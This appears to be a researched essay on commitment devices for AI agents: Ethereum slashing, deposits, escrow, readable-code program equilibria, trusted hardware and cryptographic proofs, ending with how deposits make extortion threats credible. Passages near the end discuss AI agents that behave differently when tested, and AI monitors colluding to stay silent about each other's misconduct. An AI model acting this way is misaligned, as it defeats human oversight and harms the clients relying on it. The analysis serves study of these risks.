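Ethereum uses proof of stake, which gives operators influence over the ledger in proportion to their deposits of ether, the network's currency, rather than their computing power, as in Bitcoin. An operator deposits at least 32 ether and runs a program called a validator. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* explains that a validator votes on which blocks belong in the ledger and occasionally proposes a new one. It signs every vote and proposal with its private key and earns ether for submitting them on time.

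Ethereum slashes a validator for signing any of these pairs of messages:

- two different blocks for the same turn
- two different votes for the same checkpoint, which is a regular marker in the ledger's history
- two votes of which one "surrounds" the other. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint to a later one, so a validator that has linked checkpoint 11 to 12 may not also link 10 to 13.

Two contradictory messages signed by the same validator are enough to prove a slashable offense. Any computer can check them quickly without knowing what the validator intended, and nobody can forge them without the validator's key. A validator that never signs contradictory messages therefore has almost no risk of losing its deposit by mistake, however large the deposit is.

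A validator that misses a vote loses only about as much as it would have earned by voting, because other validators can't tell a crash from a refusal to take part. The losses grow if more than a third of the stake goes offline and the network can no longer finalize new blocks, but the offline validators can stop these losses by coming back online.

### Why the penalty grows when many validators fail together

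Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. To finalise two conflicting histories, an attacker would need two-thirds of the stake to vote for each. That adds up to four-thirds, so at least a third of the stake would have to vote for both, and the signatures would prove it. Ethereum would then destroy all of that stake. The attackers would lose at least 14.6 million ether, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), which reports the asset manager Bitwise's figures for the end of September.

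One validator that contradicts itself is much less dangerous, and has probably made a mistake. Under the specification for Ethereum's *Electra* upgrade, it immediately loses 1/4096 of its deposit, or 0.0078 ether out of 32. It then has to wait about 36 days to withdraw the rest, and loses roughly 0.05 ether in that time for missing votes, by the estimate in Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. Halfway through the wait comes a "correlation penalty":

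penalty = B × 3S/T, up to a maximum of B.

B is the validator's own deposit, S is the total deposits of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after it, and T is the total of all active deposits. The table shows the losses for a 32-ether validator when T is 43.8 million.

| Deposits slashed around the same time | Correlation penalty (ether) | Total loss (ether) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 validator | 0.00007 | 0.06 |
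| 1,000 validators of 32 ether | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1 per cent of all deposits | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| 10 per cent of all deposits | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| One-third of all deposits | 32 | 32 |

Heavy penalties normally have the drawback of also punishing honest parties who make mistakes. Ethereum avoids much of this by reserving its heaviest penalties for the pattern of faults that an attack would produce. A software bug could produce the same pattern, so operators have a reason not to run the same software as everyone else.

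The immediate penalty used to be much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows it rising over successive upgrades from 0.25 to 1 ether, before Electra cut it to 0.0078. Electra also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ether. Under the old rule, such a validator would have lost 64 ether at once for an isolated mistake, but it now loses half an ether. A note by mikeneuder gives the reasoning: the penalty has to be a credible threat against serious attacks, but shouldn't discourage operators from merging their validators. (Ethereum's developers expected the next upgrade, *Glamsterdam*, in the last quarter of 2026.)

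### Mostly mistakes

Rated's *Slashings*, which runs to at least March 2026, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, the largest involving 77. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 of the total, and people staking on their own for 227. The exchange Kraken has had more validators slashed than any other operator, 108, so professional operators make these mistakes too. Altogether, slashing has destroyed about 0.001 per cent of the ether staked.

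In eth2book's *Slashing*, Benjamin Edgington writes that, as far as anyone can tell, every Ethereum slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same key on two machines, perhaps to keep a validator online if one of them failed. Both machines then vote, and sooner or later their votes differ. In September 2025, Ethereum slashed one validator and, about an hour and a half later, a group of 39. In its *Post-Mortem* (2025), SSV Labs traced both incidents to how operators had handled keys outside SSV's system. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* linked most of the 40 validators to the staking company Ankr.

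This record shows that slashing, though designed for attackers, falls mainly on careless operators, which is a good reason to keep the penalty small for isolated faults. The record can't show how many attacks slashing has prevented, because an attacker who decides not to attack leaves no trace.

The loss of about 0.06 ether can't deter anyone who stands to gain more than that from one contradiction. Edgington's one exception was a validator that contradicted itself deliberately, to attack a service that passes blocks to validators. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* argues more generally that monitoring and penalties fall short when a single breach can be enormously profitable, and cites incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

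### Which promises can an AI agent prove it has kept?

Ethereum's slashing method could enforce some promises between AI agents. Suppose agent A sells B a dataset and signs a receipt stating that B is the only buyer. If A signs another receipt stating that C is the only buyer, the two receipts prove that A lied, and a smart contract could destroy A's deposit as soon as anyone submitted them. This would also work against an agent that rented the same hour of processor time to two customers. B and C should insist on signed receipts, because A could give C the data without signing anything, which would leave no second receipt to submit.

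A also must not be able to withdraw its deposit the day after the sale, because B might not discover the second receipt for a week. Ethereum deals with this by making validators wait before they can withdraw.

Signatures don't help if the dataset is worthless. If A signs a statement that the data is excellent and B signs one that it is worthless, neither has contradicted itself, so someone has to inspect the data. That checker may itself be an automated system that nobody can take to court. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) names the lack of reliable evidence about what agents have done as one of the main obstacles to markets for AI agents.

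*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes to admit only tasks whose results a program can verify. This would exclude open-ended creative work, exploratory research and strategy without a well-defined goal. Even an admitted task may be only partly verifiable. A contract can check that code passes twenty agreed tests, but an agent could write code that passes those twenty and fails on everything else.

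### Payments, registries and escrow

Developers have begun to build the parts of a market in which AI agents could trade. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes three of them. The first, x402, lets a program pay for online services such as data and computing with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It handles only payment, so a buyer who receives junk needs some other remedy.

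ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token and records which blockchain address controls it. The reputation registry stores clients' feedback, and each marketplace decides how to turn that feedback into a score. The validation registry holds further evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a certain program. None of this necessarily identifies the person or company behind the agent.

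ERC-8183 is a draft standard for escrow. The client pays into a smart contract, which holds the money while the provider does the work and submits it. An evaluator then either releases the money to the provider or returns it to the client. This commits the client to pay for good work, and a provider that submits junk gets nothing if the evaluator notices.

Suppose a job pays $100, and doing it properly costs the provider $60 while producing junk costs $5. An honest provider makes $40. If the evaluator accepts junk 60 per cent of the time, a dishonest provider makes $55 on average, so escrow alone isn't enough. If the provider also had to stake $50 and lost it whenever the evaluator rejected the work, junk would bring in only $35 on average. (This assumes that the evaluator never rejects good work.)

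| Device | Status |
|---|---|
| Slashing of Ethereum validators | In use |
| x402 payments | Launched in May 2025 |
| ERC-8004 registries | Proposed as a standard in August 2025 |
| ERC-8183 escrow | Draft standard, proposed in February 2026 |
| Slashable deposits for AI agents' work | Research proposals |
| Compute bonds | An idea without an established design |

Gatta and colleagues don't report how many agents use x402 or either standard, and they leave it to later work to test their theory on data from such markets.

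In a compute bond, an agent would pledge computing power instead of money. Computing power is awkward to pledge, though it may seem to suit an AI agent, which can't run without a computer. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, leaving it idle for a week as security wastes $336 even if the agent keeps its promise, so the bond is partly a burn. The agent could keep using the processor during the week, but the contract would then need a way to seize a physical machine if the agent broke its word. Prepaid computing credits would avoid both problems, but losing them would be no worse for the agent than losing the same amount of cash, unless it had no other way to buy computing time.

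### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

An agent without a deposit may still behave well to protect its reputation. Gatta and colleagues ask when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest if it can abandon its identity and start again. In their model, an agent's business grows with its average rating and the length of its record. In each period, the agent either works honestly and earns a fee, or steals part of what clients have entrusted to it and starts again with a poor reputation. A better reputation brings in more fees later, but also gives the agent more to steal now.

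The outcome depends on the parameter values. In the model's standard example, the fee is 6 per cent of the agent's business and a dishonest agent can steal 70 per cent. With the largest possible amount of business per period set at 1 unit, returning to the market costs 0.05 units and a new identity attracts only 0.01 units of business. Suppose also that income is worth 10 per cent less for each period the agent waits for it, and that reputations change very slowly.

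Honest work is then worth 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 for each unit of business, counting all future fees. An agent with 0.4 units of business gets 0.24 from honesty. If it steals, it gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, pays 0.05 to return and can expect another 0.005 from its new identity, for a total of 0.235, so it stays honest. An agent with a full unit gets 0.6 from honesty but 0.655 from stealing. Stealing becomes more profitable than honesty above about 0.45 units, so clients are safest with agents that have only a modest reputation. A more patient agent, which discounts future fees by only 5 per cent per period, values honest work at 1.2 per unit and never steals.

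A stake changes this calculation. Suppose the agent has to deposit a stake equal to a certain share of the business it handles, and always loses the stake if it steals. Tying up the money costs an honest agent 3 per cent of the stake each period. The table shows the results for the impatient agent with a full unit of business.

| Stake as a share of business | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing |
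|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| 5 per cent | 0.585 | 0.605 |
| 10 per cent | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| 30 per cent | 0.510 | 0.355 |

A stake of about 8 per cent is enough to deter an agent that could steal 70 per cent, because the fees it would lose and the cost of returning provide most of the deterrence. This assumes that the contract detects every theft. If it detects only half, the stake has to be about 27 per cent, even if clients notice every theft and the agent always loses its reputation. The required stake more than triples because tying up a larger sum also makes honest work less attractive.

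The 30 per cent stake costs an honest agent 15 per cent of its income and, with perfect detection, prevents no more theft than a 10 per cent stake. Gatta and colleagues also show that raising the stake doesn't make agents that always stay honest work harder, and may make them put in less effort, because future business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

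If tying up money is expensive, a larger stake can even shrink the advantage of honesty over theft for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputations change very slowly, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as the cost of tying up the stake stays below the fee. They leave open what happens when that cost exceeds the fee and honest work is no longer profitable.

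The cost of locking up a deposit depends on what the agent deposits. Stablecoins that it could otherwise lend out are expensive to lock up, while a deposit that earns a return is cheaper. EconoTimes, for example, put the return on Ethereum validators' stake at 2.63 per cent a year before costs.

### Who bears the loss?

As Xu points out, nobody can shame an AI agent, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way, and the deposit it loses is usually its operator's money. If the operator decides whether the agent will deliver real data or junk, the deposit deters cheating as it would for any company. If the agent decides, the deposit deters cheating only to the extent that the agent's training or instructions lead it to protect the operator's money.

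An attacker who hijacks an agent may collect the gains from cheating while the operator loses the deposit. The deposit then gives the operator a reason to improve security, but it doesn't deter the attacker.

The effects of slashing also depend on who receives the money. Ethereum burns the stake it takes from validators, so nobody profits from the penalty itself. A contract between two agents could instead pay the deposit to the victim, which would compensate for some of the harm but also give customers a reason to make false complaints.

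A deposit can also fail to deter cheating when many copies of an agent share it. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies that share one deposit of $1,000, and each copy could gain $50 by cheating. If one copy cheats, the operator loses $950 overall. If all 100 cheat in the same minute, the operator gains $4,000. The contract could prevent this by allowing at most 19 open deals at once, since cheating on all of them would gain $950, less than the deposit. Baxi proposes a related cap on the total penalties an agent can owe on its open contracts. The cap rises as the agent passes tougher audits.

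Running copies of an agent can also lead to penalties for an honest operator. Two uncoordinated copies that share a key could each promise the last available processor to a different customer, much as two machines sharing a key can produce contradictory votes on Ethereum. If a market copied Ethereum's correlation penalty, one flaw in a popular model could bring heavy penalties on many operators at once. This would give operators a reason to use different models, but it could also ruin those whose only mistake was choosing the same supplier.

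### Refunds, insurance and abandoned identities

A deposit deters less if somebody else covers the loss. Suppose an operator has put down $200 and can gain $150 by cheating. If an insurer repays 80 per cent of any deposit the operator loses, the operator loses only $40 and comes out $110 ahead. The deposit would have to exceed $750 for the uninsured 20 per cent to outweigh the gain. The other agent may see the $200 deposit on the blockchain and not know about the insurance.

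Insurance is still useful for honest operators, who may otherwise avoid a market where one mistake could cost them a large deposit. An insurer could refuse to cover deliberate breaches, but it would have to prove intent. A simpler solution is to leave the first $160 of every loss uninsured, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable in this example. Xu suggests that premiums could also depend on an agent's record, and that the insurer could try to recover payouts from whoever was responsible.

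On Ethereum, the validator that adds proof of a fault to a block receives 1/4096 of the offender's deposit, exactly the amount the offender loses immediately. An operator with several validators can therefore report its own fault and recover the immediate penalty, but not the losses over the next 36 days, which now make up most of the cost of an isolated fault.

An agent that abandons its identity doesn't get back a deposit that the contract still holds, so changing names weakens a deposit less than it weakens a reputation. But the deposit may be too small if clients or contracts set it on the assumption that the agent also values its reputation. In the example from Gatta and colleagues, a stake of 8 per cent was enough because a new identity attracted hardly any business. Suppose an operator can use fake reviews from its other agents to start each new identity with 0.4 units of business.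 Without a stake, stealing in every period and starting again earns 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.23 each time, compared with 0.024 from honest work. The stake now has to be about 53 per cent of the agent's business to make honest work more profitable.

Several proposals are therefore meant to make identities harder to discard. Baxi would tie each agent's registration to a hash of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Any change to the weights would void the agent's certificate, so a modified agent would have to pass new audits. An agent that delegated a task would also be liable for its subcontractor's failures, so it could not avoid the risk by handing the work to a disposable copy.

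*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) goes further and proposes tracing every agent to a responsible human, who would receive its rewards and bear its penalties. An operator would then gain little by replacing the agent, but could no longer enter the market anonymously, and someone would have to verify that the named person was in charge. Xu recommends starting with liability for operators and shifting gradually towards insurance and deposits. That order makes sense while smart contracts can detect only some kinds of cheating, because a court can consider evidence that a contract can't read and can order an operator to pay more than it deposited.

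## Commitment through readable source code

A deposit makes it expensive for an agent to break its promise. A software agent may be able to show that it can't break its promise, because other agents can read the program that makes its decisions. If B can see that A's program will send real data whenever B does, and A's operator can't replace the program, A doesn't need to burn or deposit anything.

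### Programs that read each other

Suppose the operators of A and B each submit a program to play the dataset swap for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither operator could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

The best-known example is a program from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program equilibrium*. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the example to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both operators submit it, each gets 2. If A's operator submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither operator can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is now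 an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This exact-copy program is fragile. An extra space or a renamed variable makes the texts differ, so two programs that work the same way defect against each other. Two developers who wrote their own versions would get 1 each.

### Looking for a proof

A sturdier program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, however that program is worded. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls one such program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every possible text up to a certain length for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

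When two DUPOCs meet, both cooperate as long as the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95 per cent expected both to defect.

The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". The code alone is enough to prove that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that P has a proof short enough for the programs to find.

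The same logic can lead to mutual defection. When two copies of CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", meet with high limits on proof length, each finds a proof that the other will defect, and both defect. This happens even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC, since it cooperates by default. With a limit of only 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short.

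Critch and colleagues suspected that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD, but they couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a particular proof system. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the dataset swap, DUPOC would get 3 and CUPOD would get 0.

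Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by language models. They couldn't settle every pairing of programs, because sometimes one program needs a proof that the other's search has failed, and nobody knows how long such a proof has to be.

DUPOC also defects against cooperative programs whose code is too complicated to prove anything about. This gives operators a reason to write clear code, but it can also stop two well-meaning agents from cooperating. Search time is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, but their developers would have to know roughly what to look for.

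### Running the other program

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that if B's program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. A's program could instead run B's program and see what it does. But if B's program also runs A's, neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its action.

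Suppose both operators submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program cooperates immediately one time in ten. The rest of the time it simulates B's program, which may cooperate immediately or simulate A's program in turn. The chain is certain to end with a program that cooperates immediately, after nine simulations on average. Each earlier program copies that action, so both agents cooperate and each get 2.

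If B's operator instead submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the defection. B gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, which is less than it would get by cooperating. A gets 0.9 on average, slightly less than the 1 it would have got by always defecting.

More generally, if B's program cooperates with probability p, B gets

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

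This rises with p whenever ε is below one half, so B does best by always cooperating. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations longer.

| ε | Average number of simulations when both use the program | Payoff to a program that always defects | Payoff to the program it exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Oesterheld later showed that the simulating program and DUPOC cooperate with each other, so developers don't have to agree on a method. The exact-copy program cooperates with neither of them.

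With three agents, each program has two others to simulate. If ε = 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support every outcome that exact-copy programs can.

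### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a general result about which outcomes readable programs can support. A program equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary, as long as each player gets at least its minimum. That minimum is the most a player could secure when the others did their best to hold its payoff down, which is 1 in the dataset swap.

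The result includes some very unequal deals. Suppose A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and B's always cooperates, but each defects unless the other program's text is exactly as specified. A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and B gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If B's operator submitted any other program, B would get at most 1, so this is an equilibrium even though A takes most of the gain. The operators therefore still have to agree on a deal, even though readable code can ensure that the agents keep it.

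With more players, the outcomes can be worse still. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study players who choose rules such as "I'll go on holiday if you do". These rules can contradict each other, for instance if the other player's rule is "I'll go only if you stay at home". If every contradiction gives all the players the worst payoff in the game, then with four or more players any outcome can be an equilibrium, including one that gives a player less than it could have guaranteed itself in the original game. This is because the players can choose rules under which anyone who deviates alone creates a contradiction. A marketplace that runs agents' programs therefore needs a reasonable default for programs that contradict each other or never finish.

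### Why visible code can replace a sacrifice

In the cooperative equilibria, nobody burns resources or ties up a deposit, because each program can check what the other will do. B doesn't need to know A's goals either. Even a completely selfish operator would submit a cooperative program, since B's program would defect against any program that would cheat.

All of this depends on the visible program being the one that acts. If A's operator can swap programs after B's program has read the code, A can send junk and collect 3. Both operators know this, so they are back in the original prisoner's dilemma. Short smart contracts come closest to meeting this requirement, but most agents make their decisions elsewhere.

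Code that is only partly visible may be no better than hidden code. Duclaux and colleagues consider operators who can always change what their program does without changing what the other program observes about it. They prove that if neither side randomises over programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes in this setting are those of the original game. Testing an agent's behaviour has the same weakness, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal can pass every test and still cheat.

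### What it costs to check

Even when one agent can inspect another, it may be tempted to skip the inspection. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the system is honest, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it steals, the company gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. For $7,000, she can have the system run in a sandbox that it can't distinguish from the real situation, and see what it will do.

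If the company were always honest, Alice wouldn't pay for the check, but if she never checked, the company would steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice checks five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. In another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and Alice stays away.

A cheaper check makes the company more honest but doesn't make Alice check more often. If the check cost $1,000, the company would cheat only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice would still check five times out of six, because that is the rate at which the company gains nothing by cheating. If the check cost more than $20,000, she would do better not to deal with the company. Alice wouldn't need to check if the company put down a deposit of more than $125,000 that it was certain to lose if its system stole the money, but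 the company would then have to tie up more money than she is investing.

Inspection can have other drawbacks. Reading a negotiating agent's code may reveal the highest price its operator will pay. Kovařík and colleagues also show that simulation can leave both players worse off when their cooperation depends on one of them keeping something private.

The inspector also has to understand what it reads. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time without the strategies' names and comments, and 84 per cent of the time when the remaining names in the code were also scrambled. Models have improved greatly since then,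 but these strategies were short programs, not neural networks.

Neural networks are hard to read, but an operator can have one write a short program that acts for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents played this way. Other agents then have to understand only the program, provided that the network can't override it.

### Trusted hardware

B also needs evidence that A is running the program it has displayed. Some processors can provide this evidence by running software in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. B can compare this signed measurement with the program A has displayed.

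Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that this protection slowed language models on recent NVIDIA chips by only 1 to 3 per cent when they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. On an older chip, the H100, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent drop in the amount of work done. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited 21 to 30 per cent longer for responses. For many agents, the slowdown is small compared with the benefit of being believed.

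These studies measured speed and did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists several attacks demonstrated on such hardware, including ones that extract secrets by observing how a program uses memory. An operator who obtained the signing key could forge a measurement. B also has to trust the manufacturer.

B may still learn too little from a genuine measurement. If the program is a neural network, B learns exactly which network it is dealing with but not what the network will do. The measurement also has to cover the operator's instructions to the network, because two copies of the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. The operator could also run the approved program and ignore its decision, unless only that program holds the key needed to make payments or sign messages for A.

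Trusted hardware could also help with the dataset swap by letting an agent commit to forgetting what it has seen, an idea Schlegel and Sun discuss. B's agent could inspect A's dataset inside the sealed area, and the hardware would delete the agent's copy unless the swap went ahead. B could then check whether the data was junk before handing over its own, without A having to give its data away.

### Cryptographic proofs

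A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced an output, without anyone having to trust a chip. The operator first publishes a short fingerprint computed from the program, including its weights if it is a neural network. After each run, the operator attaches to the output a proof that the program with that fingerprint produced it from the given input. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the weights.

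Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes much longer. The zkLLM system takes just over 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters has processed a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving one step of additional training takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

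Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. At that rate the 13-minute job would take about 13 to 20 seconds, although part of the improvement comes from a faster processor, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), another recent system, FlashProve, takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a well-optimised service takes to process the same text. That might be acceptable for a single large contract but not for every message in a negotiation.

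Song also points out that most of these systems prove calculations in whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. The two can give different answers, so an honest operator may be unable to prove what its model did. FlashProve-Next checks the original calculation, allowing for rounding, and saves time by proving only a random sample of it. By default, an operator can skip almost half the computation and still pass every time. Lowering that allowance to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work.

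### A deposit on the program

An operator can also stake money on the claim that it runs a particular program. The operator publishes the program's fingerprint and deposits the stake with a smart contract. Whenever the agent acts, it signs the input it received and the action it took. Anyone who has the program can run it on the same input, and the operator loses the stake if the result doesn't match the signed action. The stake must stay locked while others check, and random choices must come from a source that the operator doesn't control.

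A stake on following the program has to be as large as a deposit on cooperation itself if the checks are equally reliable, but it can back a more complicated promise. The contract needs only a way to establish whether A followed its program, not a rule for judging whether A treated B fairly. As with any deposit, this can't show whether the input was true or the dataset was junk.

*EigenAI* (2026) applies the idea to services that run language models. If someone disputes an answer, a randomly chosen committee reruns the model inside trusted hardware and votes on whether the output is identical. If at least two-thirds vote that it differs, the operator loses its stake to the challenger and the committee. An honest rerun must therefore give exactly the same output, which ordinary software for running these models doesn't guarantee. The committee also needs a copy of the model, so the method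 doesn't suit companies that keep their weights secret.

Less thorough checks can deter an operator who would lose a deposit if caught cheating. In one experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving the beginning, the end and five randomly chosen sections out of 45 took 22 per cent as much work as proving the whole computation. A single false section would escape notice eight times out of nine, but a deposit of more than 9 units would still deter an operator who stood to gain 1 unit from it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a check that adds about 1 per cent to the operator's computing time and detects 96 per cent of altered runs, though it doesn't prove that the whole computation is correct. If this check caught deliberate cheating as often and never accused anyone falsely, a deposit of about 1.05 units would be enough to deter cheating for the same gain.

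| Method | Cost to an honest operator | What others must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Often a few per cent of speed, but up to 40 per cent with poor configuration | The manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Full cryptographic proof | From tens of times the original computation to about a thousand times | The proof system, and a fingerprint that covers the whole program |
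| Deposit with random checks | The use of the money while the contract holds it, plus any repeated computation | Whoever makes the checks, and a deposit larger than the gain from cheating |

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies operators that can secretly save money by running a cheaper model. It shows that even if the expected penalty for cheating on one query exceeds the saving, an operator may still profit by cheating on many. Suppose an operator has staked 100 units, saves 1 unit each time it cheats, is checked on 10 per cent of queries, and loses a fifth of its remaining stake whenever it is caught. Cheating once saves 1 unit and loses 2 on average. But if the contract lets the operator continue without replacing the lost stake, cheating on 1,000 queries saves 1,000 units and loses at most 100. The contract should therefore exclude an operator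 caught cheating, or require it to restore its full stake before continuing.

### When transparent agents cooperate against others

The prisoner's dilemma table shows payoffs only for the two players. If A and B are rival sellers, "cooperating" could mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. If each has the job of reporting the other's misconduct, it could mean that both stay silent. Readable code makes these agreements credible in the same way that it makes an agreement to exchange data fairly credible.

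Duclaux and colleagues investigated how much two AI agents must know about each other before they can collude in this way. They used a library of eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DUPOC. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave 0, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner lost 1. When programs could read each other fully, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had partial cooperation and some had none. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation.

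They also varied transparency, or how much each program could learn about its partner, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required confidence was 80 per cent and the signals came from how programs behaved, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached it at 0.48.

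These sharp thresholds come from a small library of simple programs, so they aren't reliable estimates for language models. Some results also assume an answer to the unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The general trend in these simulations, that agents colluded more when they knew more about each other, is more informative.

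A company that uses one AI system to monitor another therefore has a reason to let its own staff inspect both programs while keeping each program hidden from the other. Hiding the programs from each other may not be enough if the systems can recognise that they are built on the same model. When programs needed only 50 per cent confidence to cooperate, and the signals came from similarities in their code, full cooperation appeared at a transparency of just 0.07.

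## How the same devices make threats credible

Deposits, contracts and readable programs can all make an agent do what it said it would do, and they work equally well when the agent has threatened to hurt someone.

### A deposit behind an extortion demand

Suppose A can disable a system that B relies on. If A did so, B would lose 10 units and A would lose 3. A demands 8 units to leave the system alone. If B refuses, A can carry out the threat and lose 3, or back down and lose nothing. A would back down, so B has no reason to pay.

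Now suppose A first puts 4 units into a smart contract that destroys them if B refuses and A doesn't carry out the threat. The table shows A's payoffs with this contract, and what would happen if A burned the 4 units instead.

| | No device | A burned 4 units | A deposited 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B pays 8** | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| **B refuses and A carries out the threat** | −3 | −7 | −3 |
| **B refuses and A backs down** | 0 | −4 | −4 |

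With the deposit, A loses less by carrying out the threat than by backing down. B must then choose between paying 8 and losing 10, so it pays, and A gets the deposit back. As in the dataset swap, burning would achieve nothing.

Any deposit above 3 and any demand below 10 would work. If the threat succeeds, A loses only the use of its deposit for a while, just as it would if it had made a promise and kept it. Someone who saw only the deposit, the payment and the refund couldn't tell whether A had sold B something or extorted money from it. The difference is that a buyer who relies on a seller's deposit ends up better off than with no deal, while B ends up 8 units worse off than if A had left it alone.

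Failed threats do more damage than failed promises. If B refuses anyway, A carries out the threat, and A loses 3 units while B loses 10. Because A bears the smaller share of the loss, it may accept a high risk of failure. If B refuses with probability r, A's expected gain is 8(1 − r) − 3r. This is positive as long as r is below 8/11, so extortion would be profitable even if seven in ten targets refused.

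Once B has refused to pay, both sides would like to call off the threat. Schelling noticed this common interest, but also that the two sides would disagree about how to undo the commitment, since different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. If A and B could cancel the contract by agreement, B could refuse to pay and then agree to cancel. A would therefore choose a contract that nobody can cancel, but then A can't correct its own mistakes either. If A has overestimated the harm and B stands to lose only 6 units, B will refuse to pay 8, and A will still do better to carry out the threat.

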